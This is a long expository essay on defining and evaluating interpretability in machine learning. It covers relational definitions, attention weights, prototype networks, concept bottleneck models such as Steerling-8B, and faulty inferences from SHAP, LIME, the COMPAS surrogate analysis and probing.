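*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides people by role instead. For a loan, its six roles include the staff who enter the data, the managers who decide, the applicant, and the earlier customers whose records were used to train the model. Their interests can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that applicants will game the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that such roles are too coarse and too static, and that they confuse what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor may want the same detail about single cases as the model's creator but lack the creator's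 technical expertise. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) studied industry practitioners and found that interpretability also depended on the stage of a project and on negotiation between colleagues.

Whether a model is interpretable also depends on how much time its user has. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientific question that someone can study for hours. A nurse with two minutes could not read the 5,000-leaf tree that an auditor could read given two weeks.

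The relational view is right that "this model is interpretable" is an incomplete claim, but its defenders often assess something other than the model. Tomsett and colleagues assess a "machine learning system", which includes the training data, the interface and the documentation, and they measure what a person gains from its explanations. A clearer manual would then raise interpretability without any change to $f$. Zhou and Danks go further and accept that false statements can raise intelligibility, for example when a simplified description is wrong only about conditions that the user never meets. This is reasonable advice for writing a manual, but a false description doesn't make the network simpler.

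The three concepts remain distinct if interpretability depends on a model, a person and a task, because it still does not depend on an algorithm $A$ or an interpretation $e$. Similarly, a French novel is harder for some readers than for others, but its difficulty is separate from the translator's skill or the quality of a translation. A smooth translation may even be unfaithful. The distinction is less clear when a person can understand the model only through a tool, as with most black boxes. Any comparison of two models must then use the same tool for both, as Li and colleagues do with their two image classifiers.

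Access to a model can make the same difference as skill. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, want companies to give applicants true reasons without letting competitors copy the model. Suppose a rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. Under their method, the company might tell a young applicant that the reason was an income below 5,000 and an age of 20 or under. Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful, because the model does refuse everyone who meets both conditions. The company's staff can read the whole rule, but the applicant could easily and wrongly conclude that waiting until 21 would help. By Zhou and Danks's standard, the applicant has not received what an applicant needs.

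### Definitions that include the user

Recent work tries to write the person into the mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, use $h$ for the user's own reasoning (it was LIME's simple model in the previous section) and $\tau$ for a translation from the model's terms into the user's. A model $f$ is interpretable for that user if

$$\tau(f(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

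In other words, the result is the same whether someone translates the model's answer or translates the input and lets the user work out the answer. In the paper's example, a model receives two numbers about a picture of a digit and returns a third. For the input $(0, 0)$ it returns 1, which translates as "even". The input itself translates as "not a one, not red". If the only digits are zeros and ones, the user infers from this that the digit is a zero and therefore even, which matches the model's translated answer.

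Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, since some user and some translation would satisfy the equation. They also conclude that interpretability comes in degrees, because the equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. For example, the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is more interpretable to someone who knows about the tag than to someone who doesn't. Knowing about the tag lets a person predict many answers that would otherwise be baffling.

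Checking the equation for every input is infeasible for all but tiny models. A picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is actually some fifty orders of magnitude smaller, but still large enough for their argument. They propose checking a small set of concepts instead, such as "red" or "round", which together contain everything in the input that matters to the output. This makes the check feasible, but the step from pixels to concepts can remain as opaque as before.

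A more basic problem is that the equation compares only outputs. The five-leaf tree and its padded version give the same output for every input, so they satisfy the equation equally well.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers deals with this. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability for a "target entity" $h$, which may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. Whoever applies the theory first has to state what counts as interpretable for that entity. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises:

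- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If enlarging an apple raises the user's rating for "size", it must also raise the model's.
- The concepts fix the output. If the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, a new background must not change the answer.
- The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

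The third premise excludes the padded tree and reintroduces Lipton's simulatability. Other premises would produce a different theory, which Barbiero and colleagues compare to changing Euclid's postulates and getting a different geometry.

They also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Many surveys still present it as a general tendency, including Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Zhou and Danks describe and reject a simple argument for the trade-off, that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. But the best interpretable model can equal the best overall, and the language models that Barbiero and colleagues built to satisfy their premises matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones. Their result concerns an idealised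 user, though, and meeting the premises does not show that actual readers understand the models.

Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, call interpretability a deliberate modelling choice rather than an inherent property. They mean that scientists can decide how much interpretability a task requires and design the model accordingly. This is compatible with their statement that interpretability is mainly a feature of the model's form, because a feature that scientists choose is still a feature of the model.

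### Interpretability and explainability

For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning how far people can connect it to what they know about the subject. For example, an image network is interpretable to some extent but not explainable if people can see which patterns a layer responds to but can't relate those patterns to any physical quantity.

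Many authors draw the distinction differently. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. *NEWRON* (2021) summarises Arrieta and colleagues' distinction between a passive feature of a model and an active one. Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini follow a distinction by Gilpin and colleagues in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025). Beisbart and Räz discuss one by the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022).

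| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A quality of models that people can read directly | Work on black boxes, usually with a second model |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Passive: how well a person can understand the model | Active: what the model does to make its workings clear |
| Gilpin and colleagues | An understandable description of what the model does | Reasons for its behaviour that people can question and audit |
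| Erasmus and colleagues | How understandable people can make an explanation | Whether an explanation exists |
| Tomsett and colleagues | What a person gains from the system's explanations and openness | How far the system can clarify the causes of its outputs |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Structure | Scientific content |

These usages differ in substance, not just in wording. For Gilpin and colleagues, every explainable model is interpretable, but an interpretable model may not be explainable. Erasmus and colleagues have it the other way round. They think that deep networks are already explainable, for instance as chains of causes, and that the difficulty is making those explanations understandable. So "deep networks are explainable but not interpretable" is roughly true as Erasmus and colleagues use the words, but cannot be true as Gilpin and colleagues use them.

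Beisbart and Räz find the distinction by Erasmus and colleagues rather arbitrary and would treat the two words as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni explain a difference but then say they will use the words interchangeably. Using them interchangeably does little harm as long as an author also says whether a claim concerns a model, a tool or the tool's output.

### The objection that interpretability is the wrong goal

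In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan doubts that the concept is worth rescuing. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a proposed technical definition captures it. She also argues that demanding interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem, because people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose in other ways.

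Without understanding its model, a lender can check whether the model treats men and women differently by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for sex.

The newer definitions partly answer the first step because they are precise, but they also illustrate her worry. The padded tree gets a perfect score under the 2025 equation but is not simulatable in Lipton's sense. Which result is right depends on what someone wants to do. The equation may be enough for a person who only needs to predict the tree's answers, but not for one who has to find and repair a faulty question. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that there are several kinds of interpretability and proposes to distinguish them by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it.

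Beisbart and Räz call the conclusion of the second step "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself, but this is not very persuasive, because they grant that people seek to understand only things they find worth studying. Their better reply is that interpretability may be like money, which is worth having because it serves many purposes, including some its owner hasn't thought of yet.

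Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. Their examples are postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Explanation is needed when people cannot fully state what they want from a model. The paired applications work because the lender already suspects a particular kind of discrimination, but nobody would have thought to test a horse classifier for copyright tags before the heat maps highlighted one.

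In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) starts from purposes, much as Krishnan recommends, but still favours interpretability. Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem only insofar as it may stop a model from working on new patients or stop doctors and machines from making good decisions together. Grote compares three remedies: adding explanations to a black box, relying on its record of reliability, and building an interpretable model from the start. Grote finds the last most promising.

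## Models built to explain themselves

Grote's preferred remedy is to build an interpretable model from the start, which can mean either a fully interpretable model or a self-interpretable one. A fully interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is its own explanation. A self-interpretable model has a part that produces an interpretation, but the rest may be as opaque as any other deep network.

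*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) shows that even a neural network can be fully interpretable. The network detects students who "game the system" in an algebra tutoring program, for instance by guessing. Earlier researchers had worked with an expert to write down 13 patterns of this behavior, such as searching for the final hint, then giving a wrong answer, then giving a similar wrong answer. Pinto and Paquette designed their network to learn patterns of the same form. Its only learned parameters represent patterns of up to three steps, and training pushes each parameter towards 0 or 1. The network flags a sequence of actions whenever one pattern matches completely.

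The final network uses only its 132 patterns, all of which a person can read. On new data it does almost as well as the expert's patterns, with a kappa of 0.319 against 0.330 (kappa measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the network learned none of the expert's 13 patterns, and its own have 12 conditions on average, compared with about five for the expert's. That makes nearly 1,600 conditions to read instead of fewer than 70. It is still easy to explain why the network flagged a student, since one matching pattern is enough, but explaining why it did not flag a student requires checking that all 132 patterns failed.

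### When a model uses its own interpretation

Most networks are far too large for this, so developers instead build in a component that generates an interpretation. Li and colleagues argue that this component is "without doubt trustworthy" if the model bases its decisions on that interpretation.

The reasoning is appealing. An outside algorithm may report something unrelated to the model. That cannot happen if the model first computes an interpretation $e$ from the input and then computes the output from $e$ alone:

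$$x \to e \to f(x)$$

People always see the numbers in $e$ with labels, such as "importance of this word" or "similarity to this beak", but the model uses only the numbers. Researchers have closely examined the labels on three kinds of built-in interpretation: attention weights, prototypes and concept scores.

### Attention weights

Many networks that process text compute a vector $h_t$ for each word and then combine the vectors into a weighted sum:

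$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1, and the network computes its answer from $c$. Researchers came to display the weights as a heat map over the text, as if each weight measured a word's importance.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in two ways. They compared the attention weights with the gradient and with a leave-one-out measure, which removes one word and records how much the output changes. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not correlate consistently with either. This alone does not show which measure is wrong, but the gradient and leave-one-out measures correlated well with each other. Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights, first by shuffling them and later by searching for weights that differed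 as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found many such alternatives.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network reads the review "truly awful". Each vector can also hold information about neighbouring words, so both may carry the negative verdict by the time the network adds them up. If $h_1 = h_2 = h$, then

$$\alpha_1 h + \alpha_2 h = h$$

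for any weights that add up to 1. The network could put 90% of the weight on "truly" or 90% on "awful" and give the same answer. Either way, the weights correctly state how much of each vector went into the sum, but they don't tell anyone which word mattered.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied within months that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, which does not show that a trained network would produce such weights by itself. The paper therefore trains a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. It then gives the weights from each network to a simpler model that processes every word separately, so that information cannot spread between neighbouring words. The second network's weights did poorly in this test, which suggests that the original weights did contain information about the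 words.

The answer may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training failed to produce different attention weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Perhaps fewer sets of attention weights work for those tasks, or perhaps the training method didn't work on them. Either way, the fact that a network uses attention weights doesn't show that they mark the important words, so people have to establish this for each network.

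### Prototypes

Prototype networks offer a more intuitive explanation: this part of the picture looks like that part of a picture from training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and compared its reasoning to the way an ornithologist points out the features of a bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid, typically of 7 by 7 positions, with a vector $z$ at each position.
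2. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance $\|z - p_j\|^2$ between each position and each learned prototype $p_j$.
3. It converts the distances into a similarity score $s_j$ for each prototype, which is higher when the distance is smaller.
4. It computes the score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum, $\sum_j w_{cj}s_j$.

During training, the developers replace each prototype with the vector of the closest patch in a training photograph, so each prototype has a picture that people can look at. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to the equivalent network without prototypes.

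*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Two follow from the design, because the final layer is a simple weighted sum and uses only the prototypes. The third is that prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data, which no design can guarantee.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. One experiment added specially crafted noise to the images, and another used JPEG compression, which leaves small artefacts. Both could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons and make its decisions incoherent. The network had computed a small distance and used it, but "looks like" was the wrong description of that distance.

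Another difficulty is how ProtoPNet shows people where a match is. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how it enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph. Each position then covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although a deep network usually uses a larger area to compute the vector at that position. People may also be unable to tell whether a prototype stands for, say, the colour of a wing or its shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a separate method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, although the model was supposed to need no outside algorithm.

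### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is designed to have its labels set in advance. It first scores concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those scores. Training needs examples with the correct concepts as well as the correct answers. One part of the training objective rewards accurate concept scores, and another rewards accurate answers.

The second reward can corrupt the scores. Suppose a model gives articles about male athletes a score of 0.95 for "sports" and articles about female athletes a score of 0.85. Both scores are close to the correct label of 1, so the penalty for inaccurate concepts is small. But the next layer can use the difference. If it multiplies the score by 4, the contributions to the output are 3.8 and 3.4. The gap of 0.4 comes from the athlete's sex, but the display attributes it to "sports". Researchers call this "concept leakage".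 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example and points out that the contribution can correctly predict the effect of changing the score even when the label is incomplete.

One remedy is to feed the later layers the correct concept labels during training, so that they cannot learn to use extra information in the scores. Madsen and colleagues tested a weaker version on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. One run used the correct labels half the time, and another gradually stopped using them. The two runs performed equally well on language tasks. An AI judge also rated how well the words each concept promoted matched its label. The average rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 in the first run but stalled near 2.6 in the second. This is consistent with leakage but doesn't measure it directly, because the judge saw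 which words a concept made more likely, not what caused the concept to score highly. It also shows that a model can lose much of the connection between concepts and labels with no visible loss of performance.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B in an August 2026 paper. This language model has about 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck near its output. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in a block of masked tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of writing from left to right as most language models do.

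No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged 44 million passages. The company then grouped the tags, had the language model name the groups, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text with them.

Steerling's 32 layers turn the text into a vector $h$ for each position. An ordinary model would compute its output scores directly from $h$. Steerling first divides it into three parts:

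$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer is linear, so the score for any token $y$ divides in the same way:

$$\ell_y = N_y + U_y + R_y$$

Here $W_y$ holds the output layer's parameters for that token. The named concepts contribute $N_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k}$, the unlabelled ones contribute $U_y = W_y \cdot \hat{u}$, and the remainder contributes $R_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$. If the vector for "cooking" adds 4 points to the score for "oven" at full weight, and "cooking" has a weight of 0.5 in $\hat{k}$, it contributes exactly 2 points.

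The three parts would add up to exactly $h$ even if the concept vectors were random, because the remainder is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. Unless someone edits a concept, the module passes on the same $h$ that it received, so removing it from the trained model would leave every output unchanged. It is therefore debatable whether Steerling "bases its decisions" on its concepts, as Li and colleagues require.

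The module does shape the model during training, when Guide Labs randomly drops part of the remainder to make the model rely on the concepts. The company also tried removing the remainder completely in a smaller model, so that every output had to come from the concepts. It kept the remainder because accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off around 31% instead of 36% without it.

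### Agreement and validity

For Madsen and colleagues, an interpretation is faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that its numbers predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the predicted change in an output score and $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change, then

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Replacing a word with a string of zeros may only reveal how a model reacts to an input unlike any it has met. Steerling's training constantly replaces words with a mask token, so masking a word is a valid way to ask what happens without it.

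Agreement is perfect when someone edits a concept in the module itself. Removing "cooking" while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the score for "oven" by exactly 2 points, because the output layer is linear. Validity is harder to achieve. Guide Labs tried to steer a late version of the model by adding concept vectors to earlier layers, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such interventions in training, and they added some in a later stage. An AI judge's average rating of how clearly the target concept appeared in the text then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

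Steerling's input attributions do not fully meet the validity condition either. They use integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from baseline to word but not on the points between, contrary to what Madsen and colleagues say. Those points are blends of a word and a mask, whereas training either masks a word completely or leaves it alone.

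Their full definition of inherent interpretability adds three more conditions:

- The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- Each label must accurately describe its concept.
- The concepts must account for a stated minimum share of the output.

Leakage breaks the condition on labels but may leave agreement and validity intact. The definition therefore separates the truth of the numbers from the truth of the labels, a distinction Li and colleagues' claim does not make. Madsen and colleagues also say that meeting the definition does not make the whole model understandable. People can see that "cooking" was active in Steerling, but the layers that activated it are still a black box, so the model is self-interpretable without being fully interpretable.

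### What the concepts cost

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Guide Labs trained many smaller models with and without it, both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right ones. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power. The module's share of the parameters shrinks from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling.

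They describe the evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the paired comparison is narrower. Its planned budgets span a factor of about 17 for the models without the module and about 31 for those with it. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these budgets, and no Steerling-sized model without the module exists for comparison. The small models predicted Steerling's validation loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72 (lower is better).

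Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests), while six other open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trailed well behind LLaDA 8B (61.8%), which is also a diffusion model, and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%.

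These figures show that a model with a concept module can reach the level of ordinary models from 2023. It would be an extrapolation to say that one could match the best models of late 2026. The figures also don't isolate how much performance a model loses by being interpretable, because the six models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, and Guide Labs admits that its own training data contained too little mathematics and code.

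### What the developers' metrics measure

Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability. All improved with computing power in the smaller models, and these are Steerling's results:

| Metric | Better if | After main training | After a further 150 billion tokens | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
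| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (maximum 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept loss measures errors in detecting the named concepts, averaged over all 33,732. Almost all of them are absent from any one passage, so a low average is easy to get. In Guide Labs' test of the labelling model, passages had about eight predicted concepts each. If that rate is typical, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The published loss of 0.002 is rounded and could be as high as 0.0023, so it is weak evidence that Steerling detects concepts well.

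Concept contribution looks like the share of an output that people can understand, but it counts the concepts without labels too:

$$\frac{|N_y| + |U_y|}{|N_y| + |U_y| + |R_y|}$$

If the named concepts contribute 1 point to a score, the unlabelled ones 7.8 and the remainder 1.2, the metric is 0.88, about what Steerling achieves. This shows that the remainder is fairly small. Reporting the named concepts separately would be more informative.

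Independence loss measures linear overlap between the named and unlabelled parts. It became clearly worse during instruction tuning. Even a perfect value would not rule out hidden information in a named concept's score.

Known concept alignment comes closest to testing the labels. An AI judge rates how well a concept's label matches the tokens that its vector promotes most. The average rating of 3.8 is decent evidence that many concepts affect the output roughly as their labels suggest. But the judge is the same language model that named the concepts, so it may overlook its own labeling errors.

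Guide Labs also had eight annotators rate names for 34 concepts against lists of words typical of passages containing each concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the library, but the annotators compared the names with words from the training text, not with how Steerling uses the concepts.

None of these measurements would detect a "sports" score that also encodes an athlete's sex. A direct test would check whether Steerling's "sports" score still predicts the athlete's sex across many passages that are equally about sports.

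## Mistakes that follow from confusing the three

Confusing a model, an interpretation algorithm and an interpretation with one another leads to at least five faulty inferences. Each starts from a true claim about one of them and ends in an unsupported claim about another.

### "We ran SHAP on it, so the model is interpretable"

This inference confuses the interpretation algorithm with the model's interpretability, and it is easy to find in medical papers from 2026. The guidance article *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes a study of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections and states that the model's interpretability "was achieved through" SHAP. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Falls* likewise reports that the researchers addressed their model's "black-box" nature by running SHAP.

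But SHAP works on any model. If running it were enough to make a model interpretable, every model would be interpretable, and interpretability would be no reason to prefer one model over another. The falls study produced a set of attributions, which may or may not be accurate. It is still unknown whether a doctor could follow the model itself.

*Spatial AI in cancer* warns that confusing intrinsic interpretability with post-hoc explanation can make results look more reliable than they are. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies and found that only 16 reported any approach to explainability or interpretability. It concludes that using SHAP or LIME did not by itself show that the explanations were clinically meaningful, stable or useful.

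### "The interpretation looks sensible, so the algorithm works"

One mistake is to judge an interpretation algorithm by how its output looks. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label.

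A better check is to run the algorithm on a model whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any prediction. LIME found more than 90% of those features. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a much worse result for a transparent model of heart disease risk. LIME's ten strongest features included only about six of the true ten, an overlap of 0.45 as a share of all the features on either list. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because the first looked at single predictions and the second at the model as a whole. Still, a doctor reading LIME's list of heart disease features would probably have no reason to suspect the wrong entries, since they were risk factors too.

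A sensible interpretation shows only that the output matches what people expected, which can happen even if the algorithm ignores the model. Randomisation tests, which replace the model's parameters with random numbers, can detect this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence of the same problem in research on language models, where automatically written descriptions of a model's features can get high scores even on random structure.

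### "The interpretation looks absurd, so the algorithm is broken"

Sometimes an interpretation is absurd because the model itself is absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built such a model by training a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

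Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's interpretations of the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

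A student who dismissed the interpretations because nobody recognises a wolf by the snow would have blamed LIME for the classifier's fault. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without LIME, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also doesn't prove that LIME was right. The 60 photographs are better evidence for that, because the classifier's answers varied with the snow.

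Rudin describes a similar but unplanned case, in which a network for reading X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. A heat map that highlighted the lettering could easily look like a bug. Rudin is generally critical of explaining black boxes, but thinks an explanation would have exposed this problem.

The software can also be at fault. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a case where the obvious way of reading a program's output reverses the sign of every local model. An absurd interpretation is therefore a reason to investigate the model, the algorithm and how someone ran it. Editing the input, as researchers did with the copyright tag on the horse pictures, can help decide between them.

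It is hard to know how common this mistake is, because people rarely publish the interpretations they discard. Joshi and colleagues do not include it in their list of seven common gaps between evidence and claims.

### "The surrogate uses race, so the score does"

A surrogate is a simpler model that serves as an interpretation, like the one LIME fits, and it may rely on features the original model never uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

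The news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression used race, sex, age band, number of previous offences, type of charge and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether a defendant's score was higher than low. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors.

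The published coefficients give this figure for a man aged 25 to 45 who had no previous offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. The regression's constant is −1.526 and being black adds 0.477, so the probabilities of a higher score for a white and a black defendant are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}} \approx 17.9\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1.526-0.477}} \approx 25.9\%$$

With five previous offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.4%, a relative difference of only 26%.

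Rudin objects that this regression is a surrogate, and that ProPublica wrongly took it to show that COMPAS itself depends on race. COMPAS calculates its score from 137 questions, and ProPublica reported that race is not one of them. One question asks whether a parent was ever sent to jail or prison. Suppose that "yes" raises the score and that black defendants give this answer more often. Because the regression doesn't include the question, race would partly stand in for it, and the regression could predict the scores well by using a feature that COMPAS doesn't have.

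Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the real COMPAS formula from the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with little or no criminal history. These scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 after that, whereas the formula in the documentation is linear in age and would put them on a straight line. After subtracting this age effect, Rudin and her colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

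Rudin and colleagues also criticise ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age is linear. This doesn't quite fit the published regression, which divides age into three bands. A stronger objection is that the available data included none of the 22 questions on work, education and substance abuse. Rudin and colleagues admit that their own reconstruction of COMPAS could be verified only by its designers.

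ProPublica calculated error rates without a surrogate, by comparing COMPAS scores with whether defendants later reoffended, so its figures hold whatever the formula is. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

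In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejects the conclusion of racial bias and alleges errors in the regressions. Rudin and colleagues add that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Such gaps can therefore arise without race as an input, but they still matter to the people who are scored wrongly. The regression supports a narrower claim, that race helps predict COMPAS scores when the other variables in the regression are known.

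### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. One of her arguments is that nobody can rely on a surrogate that disagrees with the black box in a tenth of cases, and a surrogate that always agrees can replace the black box. This argument applies to surrogates but not to every interpretation. The gradient of the lender's formula, for instance, was exactly right but contained much less information than the formula.

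Rudin's evidence about accuracy is more persuasive. In the Broward County data, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. She suggests banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable models perform.

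The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. Ribeiro and colleagues had objected that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives a newer reply. It compares models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an interpretable model had 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP's explanations of the black box had 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations works well, because it keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

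The SHAP-based predictor was slightly worse than the interpretable model, so the explanations did not capture what made the black box better. Someone whose result depended on what the explanations missed would not learn the real reason for it. A good AUC also doesn't show that a surrogate relies on the same features as the original, which was Rudin's complaint about COMPAS. Small gains in accuracy may justify a black box for some purposes, but they are a weak justification to give a defendant who wants to contest a score.

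### "The activations contain it, so the model uses it"

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. Researchers who conclude from this alone that the network uses the information are confusing what an interpretation algorithm can extract with what the model does.

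Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method removes a property from the activations and checks whether BERT gets worse:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $W$, to predict the property from the activations $h$.
2. Project $h$ onto the directions that the classifier ignores, so that $Wh = 0$.
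3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Give the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Four of their six properties show the contrast:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
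|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
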